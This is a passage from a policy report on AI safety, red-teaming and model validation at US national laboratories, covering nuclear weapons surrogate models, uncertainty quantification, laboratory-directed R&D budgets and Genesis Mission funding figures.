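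This continues some of what FASST's supporters wanted. Madireddy's (2025) lecture at Argonne's summer supercomputing course, *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks*, used slides credited partly to Rick Stevens and to the evaluation team of AuroraGPT, the laboratory's science model. The evaluation work evidently continued after the larger proposal failed.

One line of assurance research at Pacific Northwest studies accidental memory errors rather than attacks. Computer memory occasionally changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and a large machine has more memory in which this can happen. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced such errors into commercial-scale language models and found that the models did not cope well, although earlier studies, mostly of classification models, had suggested that neural networks do. Overall accuracy could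 look fine even when a closer reading of the answers revealed damage, so a single accuracy score may not be enough to justify approving a model.

Pacific Northwest has also moved some AI research into the defense of its own network, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026). Researchers who protect their own employer learn quickly whether a method is any good, although a laboratory has obvious reasons not to publish the failures.

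Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's public work is closer to ordinary academic research. The lab's *Evaluating Trust and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two papers that its staff wrote with outside colleagues on how far people can trust these models.

The groups' subjects overlap less than one might expect. Oak Ridge focuses on attacks against systems that security agencies use, while Argonne focuses on scientific assistants. Oak Ridge shares the fewest results, at least for its main tool. One possible reason is that a partner agency that pays for a test of its own system may not want the weaknesses published, but that wouldn't explain the lack of results for public models.

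### What a supercomputer or a clearance adds

Researchers outside the laboratories do this kind of work on much smaller machines. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), an automatic red-teaming program for AI models that write code, used ten GPUs. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety lends outside researchers time on an 80-GPU cluster, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. The table estimates how these systems would compare if every GPU worked at the same speed as in Photon. It assumes that Photon's 60,000 prompts came from the same 1,920 GPUs, and it ignores differences between chips.

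| Machine | GPUs | Prompts per hour | Time for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCodeAgent's cluster | 10 | 310 | 8 days |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 80 | 2,500 | 1 day |
| Photon on Frontier | 1,920 | 60,000 | 1 hour |

The supercomputer therefore saves a week on a single model. That matters to an agency with a deadline but hardly to a doctoral student. The time saved matters more to someone who wants to compare 50 models or repeat the whole search after each update.

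Memory is a more serious obstacle than speed. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. RedCodeAgent's ten GPUs have 480 gigabytes in total, so a model of that size wouldn't fit. It would fit on the cluster of 80, and a university can rent something similar for a few days. Outside scientists, including those at universities, can also apply for time on Frontier, which is a public research facility.

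Staff with security clearances can examine the AI in a military aircraft or a system for detecting secret nuclear work, and they can learn from intelligence agencies which attacks foreign governments actually attempt. Sadovnik said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security* that a laboratory can also carry lessons from one agency to another. If the Air Force finds a weakness in an image classifier, Homeland Security may well have the same one, and neither agency would tell a university about it.

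Frontier is an unclassified machine, so Oak Ridge can't fully combine the two advantages there. Photon can attack a public model on Frontier very quickly, but staff would have to test a classified model on a separate secure computer, probably a smaller one.

A security clearance or a faster computer doesn't make a researcher better at inventing attacks. Photon starts from a catalog of attacks in the published literature, much of it from universities and companies, and Lantern's attacks come from that literature too. More computing also can't prove that no weaknesses remain. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If that approach is right, Photon may be most useful for quick, repeated tests of models already in service.

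## Checking AI that is used in nuclear weapons work

An AI program can give a weapons engineer a wrong prediction even if nobody attacks it. The weapons laboratories want to use AI to predict how warheads and their parts will behave, but the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so nobody can check a doubtful prediction with a full test. Of all the laboratories' safety research, checking this kind of AI has the strongest reason to be done at the laboratories, because it can require people with security clearances, weapons data and secure computers all at once.

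### What the weapons laboratories want AI for

NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (2023) describes uses for AI throughout a warhead's life. AI would help scientists find new materials, such as safer explosives. Designers would explore more options with surrogate models, which are fast, learned substitutes for slow physics simulations. Factories would use AI to screen parts for defects. Once a weapon is in service, AI would compare the weapon's inspection data with its "digital twin", a computer model of that weapon, to detect aging early.

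NNSA reported that surrogate models ran up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation with "only limited degradation in accuracy", but it gave no figure for the loss of accuracy. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization, reported in early 2026 that Los Alamos and Livermore both claimed to have made warhead design computation 20 times faster.

The best public example is NNSA's test vehicle Aires Tide, which measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to NNSA, developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. In May 2026 scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), argues that the method matters more than the vehicle because it could speed up the development of future weapons.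 But Aires Tide is weak evidence that AI could safely design a nuclear explosive, because engineers can't test an explosive and fix the design if it fails, as they can with a test vehicle.

Some of the Genesis challenges would also reduce physical testing. The Department of Energy hopes that AI will "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing" of weapons materials. The department says a challenge added in summer 2026 would cut the development of weapon components "from years to months". Accurate models would justify fewer tests, but testing is also the main way to find a model's errors.

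### Turning eight decades of paper into data

The original 26 Genesis challenges included "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research". The government has more than 80 years of records from classified experiments and nuclear tests, and much of this exists only as notes, printed pages and photographs. The Department of Energy proposed roughly this process:

1. Staff pick out the most valuable records and scan them.
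2. Software reads the text and images and extracts the information.
3. Other software works out the three-dimensional shape of an object from drawings, and divides it into the small cells that a simulation needs.
4. The system links the result to the outcomes of historic tests.
5. Everything goes into a secure central archive with standard labels, access controls and quality checks.

DOE expected this to cut the work of manual cataloging by about a factor of ten.

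Errors could enter at the second and third steps. Software that reads 99.9% of numbers correctly would still get five wrong in a report with 5,000 numbers, and a number with a misplaced decimal point looks like any other number. Reconstructing shapes is riskier because a drawing may omit a dimension that everybody in the workshop knew, and the software may fill in a plausible value.

One check is to simulate the reconstructed object and compare the result with the historic test. This works only if nobody has adjusted the reconstruction to make the two agree. The laboratories could also link every number to its original scan, mark the values that software inferred, and have people reread a random sample.

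The revised list, from around the July 2026 summit, no longer includes the archive challenge as a separate item. A broader challenge now calls for AI agents to "translate historical and acquired nuclear-stockpile relevant information" into design and production choices, while weapon professionals remain responsible for the technical judgment. The Department of Energy doesn't mention digitization or its quality checks there, although that work may well be continuing.

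### What a model's answer can be compared with

Without new nuclear tests, the laboratories have three kinds of evidence about whether a model is right.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a surrogate reproduces the slower program | Both may be wrong in the same way |
| Partial experiments | How a material or component behaves | They don't reproduce a full nuclear explosion |
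| Old test data | How a complete device behaved | There are few tests, and designs and materials may have changed since |

NNSA says a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples. The United States carried out only about a thousand nuclear tests, of many different designs. The laboratories therefore have to supplement the real data with simulations, and a model trained on simulations also learns the errors in them.

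To check whether a model can predict test results or has only memorized them, engineers need some real results that were not used to train it. If a laboratory trains its model on every old test in the digitized archive, it will have no results left for an independent check, and nobody can produce more. It would be wise to set some aside before training begins.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

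Engineers have long-established methods for deciding how much to trust a simulation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that those equations are the right ones for the real object. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be.

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, adapt these methods to learned models. Jakeman works at Sandia and his three coauthors at universities. Their running example is a glacier in Greenland, but the steps would be much the same for a weapon part:

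1. **Define the purpose.** The team writes down what the model must predict, how accurately, and under what conditions people will use it.
2. **Verify the code.** Engineers give the program artificial problems whose answers they already know.
3. **Verify the solution.** They try realistic benchmarks and retrain the model with different data samples and random starting points. In an ordinary simulation, a finer grid should reduce the error at a known rate. Neural networks mostly have no such known rate, and their error may stop falling as they get more data.
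4. **Calibrate.** They adjust uncertain physical inputs, such as the friction under the glacier, until the trained model matches observations.
5. **Validate.** They compare its predictions with real observations that played no part in training or calibration.
6. **Quantify the uncertainty.** They combine the effects of noisy inputs, limited data, chance in the training process and flaws in the model's basic form, and give a range instead of a single number.

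Solution verification currently tends to be a single test on data held back from training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient, partly because it doesn't show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. The test also can't show how the model performs under conditions outside both the training and test data.

### A model that is accurate only inside its data

Suppose a seal starts with a strength of 100 and weakens according to the formula 100 − *t*²/50, where *t* is its age in years. Engineers don't know this formula, but they have measured the strength of seals aged 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. They fit a very simple learned model, a straight line, to these measurements, and the best fit is about 112.3 − *t*.

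| Age in years | True strength | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (held back) | 89.4 | 89.3 | −0.1 |
| 27 (held back) | 85.4 | 85.3 | −0.1 |
| 40 | 68.0 | 72.3 | +4.3 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 62.3 | +12.3 |

The model does very well on the two seals that the engineers held back, and its largest error anywhere in the training range is about 0.3. At age 50, which is outside that range, it predicts a strength of 62.3. If the seal must have a strength of at least 60, the model passes it even though it has failed. An error range based on the held-back seals would make this worse, because it would show 62.3 plus or minus a few tenths, which is entirely above 60.

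More measurements between 20 and 30 years might not help, because if each could be off by half a point, the engineers could hardly distinguish the line from the true curve. It would help to fit several kinds of model and see where their predictions differ. A line and a curve would agree at age 25 but differ by 12 points at age 50, which would be a good reason to test an old seal. The method fails if all the models share a mistaken assumption.

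Predicting a warhead's future is partly a problem of this kind, because the oldest parts are always at the edge of the data. Jakeman and colleagues report progress on estimating such errors for hybrid models, which put a learned component inside trusted physics equations. They think estimating them for purely learned models still needs significant research.

Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) finds that the use of AI in civilian reactor work has often outpaced formal understanding of the methods. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) recommends checking that DOE's models obey conservation laws and use consistent units. This would catch a model that predicts energy appearing from nothing, but the straight line for the seal would pass these checks.

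### How the laboratories score trustworthiness

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), from Sandia and Los Alamos, present a scorecard in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. They rate an AI system for one task on five subjects, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. They tried the scorecard on ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for a nonproliferation analyst, and on PhaseNet, which picks out earthquake waves in Italian recordings.

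| Subject | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| How well its performance is known | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The top row rates how much is known about each model's performance, not how well it performs. PhaseNet scores higher because researchers had measured its performance on the actual task, with an error range. ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but the authors knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, and it had just 100 questions.

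GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models would get some of the same low scores. It got a 1 for transparency because users can't examine its weights, and it lost points on security because users' questions go to OpenAI. Running a model inside a laboratory keeps the questions there, and staff can study the weights if the developer allows it.

Steinmetz and colleagues scored both systems themselves and acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective. The scorecard is meant to help people rely on AI more sensibly, but they didn't test whether seeing the scores has that effect.

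Other laboratory work is at an early stage too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a nuclear deterrence project on judging predictions made from scarce, expensive experimental data. At Livermore, Youngsoo Choi and colleagues wrote a position paper on what a scientific foundation model should be and how to make it reliable. The podcast *Science in Parallel* (2025) introduced their work by describing "a big gap" between hopes for such models and their current trustworthiness.

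In 2023 NNSA adopted an interim rule for high-consequence decisions. Until researchers solve these problems, staff may use AI only for validated solutions or with a human in the loop. The "or" leaves a large gap, because it seems to allow an unvalidated model as long as a person supervises it. That person is a safeguard if they can run the full simulation or order an experiment, but someone who can only judge whether the model's answer looks right would probably have approved the 50-year-old seal.

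### The cloud for Secret Restricted Data

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with Amazon Web Services, for Restricted Data up to the Secret level. It was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, which in practice lets NNSA's sites share it. The authorization covers the computing environment, not the accuracy of any AI model in it. NNSA did not say whether the cloud may hold the more restricted Sigma categories.

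The cloud supports product development, simulation and data analysis, and will host NNSA's first Genesis workloads. Its main benefit is that a designer at Livermore and an engineer at a weapons factory can use the same tools on the same data. It could also improve the testing of AI models, because one laboratory could write a set of secret questions and another could repeat the test on the same version of a model. However, NNSA didn't list testing among the cloud's uses.

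Putting so much in one place could also create a "single point of attack," which was Kaushik's worry about FASST. The weapons laboratories have tried an alternative called federated learning, in which each site trains a shared model on its own data. The sites exchange only the updated weights, so the raw data stays where it is. After about a year they had a prototype, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). An attacker could still try to extract secrets from the finished model.

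### Updates, monitoring and audit behind the barrier

A commercial frontier model, which Williams doesn't name, helped design Aires Tide. The laboratories ran it on classified computers with no outside connection, and with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". Isolating a model this way, as on Venado, changes three things about how people can check it.

Updates arrive late, so the laboratories' copy of a model may still have a flaw that the developer has already fixed for the public. But slow updates are partly an advantage, because validation applies to only one version of a model and staff should repeat it after every update. This gives them a reason to delay updates.

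**Monitoring** becomes the laboratory's job, because the developer can't see the conversations. A filter like Anthropic's nuclear classifier would be little use there, since the users' work is designing nuclear weapons. The laboratory has more reason to look for wrong answers and for employees who collect secrets they don't need.

Outside audits are very difficult because few independent researchers have the necessary clearances. Researchers without clearances can test the public version of the model, but because of the special guardrails, their results may not apply to the laboratory's copy. NNSA could partly make up for this by also testing the isolated model on unclassified physics problems and publishing those scores.

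### Human control of nuclear use

Williams wants much more AI in weapons design, but he says decisions to use the weapons are "reserved for the President alone" and that AI can support human decision-makers but never replace them. This continues an older policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. NSPM-11 also calls for controllable AI in national security work generally.

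These statements don't limit how much of the president's information can come from AI. Two Genesis challenges could contribute to that information. One would help emergency teams assess nuclear threats by "embedding AI into critical decision loops". The other would analyze the debris after a nuclear explosion to help identify who was responsible, so that the United States can retaliate. If the AI identified the wrong country, the president would still decide whether to retaliate, but might have little time to question the evidence.

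DOE made its descriptions of these two challenges less specific about safeguards between February and the summer of 2026. It had originally asked for "rigorous red-teaming" and "auditable human-approval workflows" in the emergency system, and for uncertainty quantification and expert oversight in the debris analysis. DOE left all four out of the revised versions, though it still asked for the emergency system to be auditable and report its uncertainty. The descriptions are one-page summaries, not engineering requirements, so the teams may be doing the work anyway.

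The public can read NNSA's strategy, the researchers' proposed methods and a few success stories. NNSA and the laboratories do not appear to have published an error rate for any AI model used on the stockpile, the standard a model must meet before a designer relies on it, or an example of a model that failed validation. The military, not DOE, runs the systems that warn of an attack and transmit the president's orders, and Williams doesn't discuss whether they use AI.

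## Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds

A laboratory can use Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) funds to start research on AI safety without waiting for a sponsor. LDRD is a share of the budget that the director may spend on research the laboratory chooses. It came to about $1 billion across the 17 laboratories in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos have both used it for work on the security or testing of AI. Although LDRD is a good source of money for starting such work, it is a poor one for continuing it.

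### From overhead charge to finished project

The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, let the laboratories keep some money for their own ideas so that they could react quickly to new science and hold on to good staff. DOE made this a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name six years later, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The current rules are in an order that DOE approved on August 5, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026). The process works roughly like this:

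1. The laboratory adds a uniform percentage to the cost of nearly all its work, whoever is paying for it. Large construction projects are exempt.
2. The charges go into a pool.
3. Staff propose projects. The order says that a "significant number" should come from individual researchers or small teams.
4. Panels inside the laboratory review the proposals for scientific quality and choose among them.
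5. DOE's local field office approves the laboratory's plan for the whole program, at least once every five years.
6. A project normally ends within 36 months. The team then sends a report to DOE's research database, as far as classification allows.

The fifth step is new. Under the previous order, DOE had to review and agree to every project before work began. Its field offices no longer have to do this, which should save time but also removes the only check from outside the laboratory on individual projects.

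At Los Alamos, senior leaders choose the subjects of some projects, called "Director's Initiatives", and invite the proposals. Reviewers then check whether the science is sound, but the proposals don't compete with others, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* (2026).

The order also bars laboratories from using LDRD money to supplement a task that DOE or another customer already funds. With a few exceptions, they also can't use it to start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals.

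### Limits and totals

Congress sets different limits for different laboratories. Under the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), DOE must let each of the three weapons laboratories spend at least 5% and at most 7% of its national security funding from DOE on LDRD. The other contractor-run laboratories have no minimum, and a 2014 spending law limits them to 6%. A general provision of the U.S. Code still has an older limit of 8%, but Oak Ridge applies the 6% limit. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE runs itself, may use a rate no higher than the others'.

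The table uses DOE's figures for fiscal year 2025. The last column is simply spending divided by projects.

| Laboratory | Cost of other work, $ million | LDRD rate | LDRD spending, $ million | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 4,842.7 | 5.48% | 265.4 | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | 4,101.4 | 5.54% | 227.3 | 443 | $513,000 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 2,985.7 | 5.92% | 176.8 | 247 | $716,000 |
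| Oak Ridge | 2,127.1 | 3.07% | 65.4 | 217 | $301,000 |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,582.6 | 2.99% | 47.4 | 229 | $207,000 |
| All 17 laboratories | 23,687.1 | 4.25% | 1,006.8 | 2,648 | $380,000 |

The weapons laboratories do about half of the national laboratories' work but have two-thirds of the LDRD money. Fermilab, at the low end, charges 0.74% for LDRD and has only $3 million to spend. A scientist with an unfashionable idea about AI safety is therefore much more likely to get it funded at Livermore than at a physics laboratory.

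Spending was $734 million in fiscal year 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*, and rose by 37% over the next four years, before adjusting for inflation. The number of projects rose by only 11%.

### What a 3% rate buys

Oak Ridge, for example, did $2,127 million of other work in the year, and its pool was 3.07% of that, or about $65 million. The pool supported 217 projects, which cost an average of about $300,000 each in the year.

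Most of that money is already committed when a year begins. If every project lasts three years, only a third of Oak Ridge's pool becomes free each year, or about $22 million, enough for 72 new projects. The assumption is realistic at least for Los Alamos, which counted 149 of its 442 projects as new in 2025. Oak Ridge's 72 new projects have to cover fusion, medical isotopes, neutron science and many other fields as well as AI. If Oak Ridge charged the full 6%, it would have about $128 million, enough for roughly 425 projects of the same size, but its sponsors would get less for their money.

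Project sizes vary widely around the average. At Los Alamos, a "seedling" project to test the riskiest part of an idea gets about $150,000 for one year. An ordinary exploratory project gets about $350,000 a year for three years, and a large directed project gets about $2 million a year. The 19 Director's Initiatives averaged $2.6 million each in 2025. A seedling might pay for an initial study of one way to fool a model, but a program to test every new model across the laboratory would need funding closer to that of a Director's Initiative.

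The sponsor's side of the calculation is also simple. Suppose an agency sends Los Alamos $1 million. The laboratory adds 5.54% to the cost of the work, so the work itself can cost $1,000,000 ÷ 1.0554, or about $947,500. The other $52,500 goes to LDRD. (This ignores the laboratory's other overhead charges, which are separate.)

### Projects on AI security, testing and trust

The clearest example of AI security research is the Oak Ridge project "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale". Its five members include Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik of CAISER, the laboratory's center for AI security research. In its report on projects that finished in fiscal year 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) lists the title, the members and a notice that the results are Controlled Unclassified Information. The project may have contributed to Photon, Oak Ridge's automated search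 for weaknesses in AI models, since the title fits and Begoli promoted Photon, but the entry is too short to confirm this.

Oak Ridge published summaries of five of the six projects that finished under its AI initiative, withholding only the summary of the one plainly about attacking AI models. Disclosing how many models the team tested would probably have done no harm.

"Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications", also at Oak Ridge, was mostly about weather and water, although it had the most promising title. The team aimed to make AI predictions about the Earth easier to explain and to give them reliable uncertainty ranges. It built one model that forecasts water flow into reservoirs up to 30 days ahead and another that distinguishes types of flood, with 92% accuracy for river floods and 80% for slow coastal surges. It also trained a large weather model that ran efficiently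 on 65,536 of the Frontier supercomputer's graphics processors. The team later adapted that model to regional problems such as drought and hydropower.

Some of this work provides useful assurance, because a dam operator who knows how uncertain a forecast is, and which weather data it depends on, can better decide when to ignore it. But most of the reported achievements are better predictions. Oak Ridge describes no general method from the project that another team could use to check a different kind of AI.

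Both projects were part of Oak Ridge's Director's R&D Program, where the average project cost about $450,000 that year. Oak Ridge does not give the cost or length of either one.

The Los Alamos project is probably the largest of these. "Artificial Intelligence for Mission: Test, Evaluation, and Risk" is a Director's Initiative led by statistician Earl Lawrence. It studies how well AI performs in the laboratory's fields, including materials, biosecurity and energy, and what could go wrong where mistakes have serious consequences. Los Alamos doesn't publish the project's cost. Such initiatives typically last one or two years.

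The project shares its name and leader with ArtIMis, a three-year effort to build AI for the laboratory's missions. *Can a single AI model advance any field of science?* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that ArtIMis had about 100 researchers, with separate teams for measuring AI performance and assessing its risks. *Artificial Intelligence for Mission* (Lawrence, 2024) called test and evaluation "a vital open problem" for critical work, and the LDRD project looks like an attempt to address it. Los Alamos expects the project to produce an "agile pipeline" for testing, risk assessment and deployment, but has not yet reported results. The same people are building AI and working out how to test it, so they are partly checking their own work.

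Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a project on "appropriate trust in AI". The project's title suggests that it compared what users think of a system with how they or the system perform. This matters because NNSA's 2023 interim rule relies partly on human supervisors to catch AI's mistakes. Sandia also has a larger campaign on digital assurance for "high consequence systems", which covers digital systems in general rather than AI models in particular. It has projects on mapping possible attacks and partly automating the search for vulnerabilities.

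### The share of AI projects that are about safety

Oak Ridge's list of finished projects allows a rough estimate. Of the roughly 95 projects that finished in fiscal year 2025, 13 count as AI projects because they named AI or a type of machine learning in their titles or belonged to the AI initiative. A project counts as safety work only if its title shows that its main subject is the security, testing or assurance of AI itself.

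Two of the 13 projects (15%) pass: the vulnerability project and the assurance project. If projects were judged by their published results instead of their titles, the assurance project would arguably fail, leaving one of 13 (8%).

The rule excludes three projects that use AI to protect something other than the AI itself. One of them trained AI agents to defend a computer network by setting up decoys. They could do this on network layouts they hadn't seen before, and their skills carried over from a simple simulation to a more realistic one. The reported results don't show whether an attacker could fool the agent itself. The other two projects detect attacks on vehicles and on small connected devices. The rule also excludes a project on "credible, trustworthy" discovery of materials, because its goal was to find new materials. Including it would raise the share to 23%.

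All of these shares are well above the 3% in the July list of Genesis projects. This may mean that scientists pick safety subjects more often when they can choose their own, but one or two projects are too few to prove it. Oak Ridge also has a center for AI security, so other laboratories may well have a lower share. The count includes only finished projects and doesn't measure funding.

### Good for starting work, poor for sustaining it

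A new subject has no sponsor because no agency has yet budgeted for it. LDRD can still fund it, since a researcher only has to convince the laboratory's own reviewers, who may know the researcher and can take a chance on an odd idea. Funding can also come fairly quickly. Many calls for proposals are annual, but late in fiscal year 2025 Los Alamos added rolling calls with shorter cycles, which would suit a field where a new model can raise new questions within weeks.

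Recruitment is probably just as important, since AI specialists can earn much more in industry. At Los Alamos, 439 of 701 postdoctoral researchers (63%) had LDRD support in 2025, a count that includes anyone who charged as little as a tenth of their time to the program. Of the 65 postdocs who joined the permanent staff that year, 39 had received such support. A young researcher can use LDRD funds to study AI failures without first finding a military or agency sponsor for the work.

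AI testing can't be finished in 36 months, because each new model has to be tested, test sets need new questions, and somebody has to maintain the software. LDRD normally pays for none of this after a project ends. Because LDRD money can't be used to top up sponsored tasks, it also can't fill the gap if a sponsor later pays for only half of the work. Lawrence recalled that when he agreed to lead ArtIMis, he had "no idea" what he would do after it.

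Four of the 12 initiatives in Oak Ridge's Director's R&D Program closed in fiscal year 2025, including one on detecting secret nuclear activity. The AI initiative did not close.

Defenders of the time limit can reasonably argue that without it, old projects would soon use up the pool and leave no money for new ones, and that a successful idea should find a customer. Los Alamos, for example, began its small Kilopower space reactor with LDRD money and licensed the technology to a company in 2020. But while a company can sell a reactor, a secret set of questions about weapons has perhaps one or two possible buyers, all in the government, and its value may lie in showing that an AI system they want to use isn't ready. Safety research is therefore more likely than most to stop when its LDRD money does, unless an agency agrees to pay for it, as several have for CAISER.

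### The complaint that LDRD is a tax

Congress has complained for decades that LDRD takes money from programs Congress meant to fund. In 2000 the House Appropriations Committee objected that the laboratories took LDRD money "off the top" of every program, which protected LDRD from cuts at the expense of everything else. The committee wanted to keep the limit at 4% and give LDRD its own line in each budget, where members could see it. The final agreement with the Senate allowed 6% and asked for a yearly financial report instead.

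The committee returned to the subject in a report on the 2004 budget and called the charge a "tax". DOE's report to Congress reprints its two main objections. One was that directors could pool defense and civilian money, which Congress decides on separately. The other concerned outside agencies, which had to sign a statement that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with their own spending laws. The committee's investigators found that only slightly more than half of these customers could reliably certify that it was consistent with those laws. Most signed anyway because they saw "no real alternative". The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, was reviewing the program, and the committee said it would consider the results before changing how LDRD was funded.

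The sums are larger now. In fiscal year 2025, other agencies and outside customers paid for $4.0 billion of work at the laboratories. At each laboratory's LDRD rate, they contributed roughly $170 million to LDRD. The Defense Department's work at Sandia alone would have contributed about $71 million of this.

The laboratories reply that sponsors get their money's worth because LDRD helps pay for the modern equipment and good scientists that agencies want when they hire a laboratory. DOE now tells each agency in advance how much of the agency's money will go to LDRD. Every laboratory checks that defense, civilian and homeland security customers each get at least as much relevant research as they paid for. The Secretary of Energy affirms to Congress that other agencies benefit.

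That check is easy to pass because one project can count for several customers. Suppose defense customers put $60 into a pool and civilian customers put in $40. If every project is relevant to both, each group can claim $100 of relevant research. Research on AI security would pass especially easily, since nearly every agency uses AI. This doesn't make the claim false, but a sponsor can learn little from it about what its own share bought.

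Los Alamos also points out that LDRD contributed to 38% of its unclassified publications with less than 6% of the lab's budget. This is impressive, but the comparison isn't quite fair because much of the rest of the budget goes to making and maintaining weapons, work that isn't meant to produce papers.

Congress hasn't consistently acted on its complaint. It gave the weapons laboratories their guaranteed 5% in 2015, and it later barred them from using LDRD money for general overhead. The tax argument is strongest where a sponsor has no other laboratory to go to. It is weaker as an objection to AI safety research, because agencies that buy AI systems benefit when someone has looked for flaws that no single agency would have paid to find.

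### Whether Genesis has redirected the money

Some LDRD money has apparently gone to the Genesis Mission. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, lists LDRD among the sources of the program's early funding, after DOE's regular appropriations, in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. It gives no amount, and DOE does not appear to have published one. The LDRD figures for fiscal year 2025 don't cover Genesis, because that year ended almost two months before the president created the program.

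The August 2026 order doesn't mention Genesis, and its ban on adding LDRD money to funded tasks should stop a laboratory from moving that money into a Genesis project that DOE already pays for. But a director who wants to please DOE can choose new LDRD projects that prepare for Genesis without breaking this rule. The order requires the program to align with DOE's "mission focus", and DOE no longer has to agree to each project, so this shift could happen without any formal decision.

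This could increase or reduce funding for AI safety research. A director might pay for research on reliable agents because the Genesis platform needs it, or might spend the money on building more agents. DOE's report on fiscal year 2026 would be the first to show how directors spent the money, if it lists projects by name as earlier reports have. The report on 2025 came out in March 2026, so the next one is likely in the spring of 2027.

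## Appropriations, outside sponsors and company contributions

LDRD is a small part of the laboratories' funding. In fiscal year 2025, Congress paid for most of their other work through DOE's budget, while other federal agencies and outside customers paid for about 17%. Companies have since promised the Genesis Mission large amounts of computing and access to their models. The source of funding affects what the laboratories study and who can read about it.

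### Who sets the question and who sees the result

| Channel | Who sets the research question | Who may see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science programs | DOE picks topics and scientists propose projects | Usually anyone, in published papers |
| NNSA weapons and nonproliferation programs | NNSA and its laboratories | Often only people with a clearance and a need to know |
| Work for other agencies | The agency that pays | Whoever that agency allows |
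| Company tools and computing | The scientist, within the company's terms | Depends on the agreement |

The Office of Science funds AI research mainly through its computing program, which received $1.12 billion in fiscal year 2026. That program funded SelfGrader, the jailbreak detector. Scientists have the most freedom with this funding, though DOE still chooses the topics. In its March 2026 call for Genesis proposals, DOE listed the Office of Science as the only office that would fund the topic on cybersecurity for AI workflows.

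NNSA has two relevant accounts. Weapons Activities, at $20.4 billion in 2026, includes the simulation program and its computers, so checking AI used in warhead work would normally be funded there. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation is about a tenth as large and funds research on detecting secret nuclear work abroad.

When another agency hires a laboratory, it describes the task, agrees to cover the full cost and sends the money through DOE. CAISER's projects for the Air Force and Homeland Security appear to work this way.

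### Reconciling the Genesis figures

DOE, the White House and the press have quoted at least five totals for the Genesis Mission.

| Figure | What it is | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 | First awards, mostly to laboratories | DOE appropriations, including a 2025 tax and spending law |
| $293 million, March 2026 | Call for proposals by six DOE offices | DOE appropriations |
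| $159 million, October 2026 | 12 Phase II projects | DOE's Office of Science; probably overlaps with the March call |
| $2.5 billion, November 2026 | Companies' tools and computing | Commitments in kind |
| More than $5 billion, July 2026 | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Those agencies' own budgets; may include DOE's awards |

The executive order that created Genesis committed no money. The first awards, which totaled $320 million, came partly from the 2025 law, which gave DOE $150 million and NNSA $115 million for AI, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The awards included $30 million for ModCon, the consortium that builds models for the platform, and $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Some of the other awards came from competitions DOE had opened in 2024, so not all of the $320 million was for new activity.

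The $159 million is probably part of the $293 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) presents the 12 projects as part of the same first-year group as July's, and their average of $13.25 million is within the $6 million to $15 million that the March call allowed for Phase II. But the totals don't quite fit. If 270 of the 278 July projects were Phase I projects that received the minimum of $500,000, they would cost $135 million. Adding the $159 million gives $294 million, which is already over the total without Prometheus or any other large July project. A likely explanation is that the $159 million covers three years and depends partly on money that Congress hasn't yet provided.

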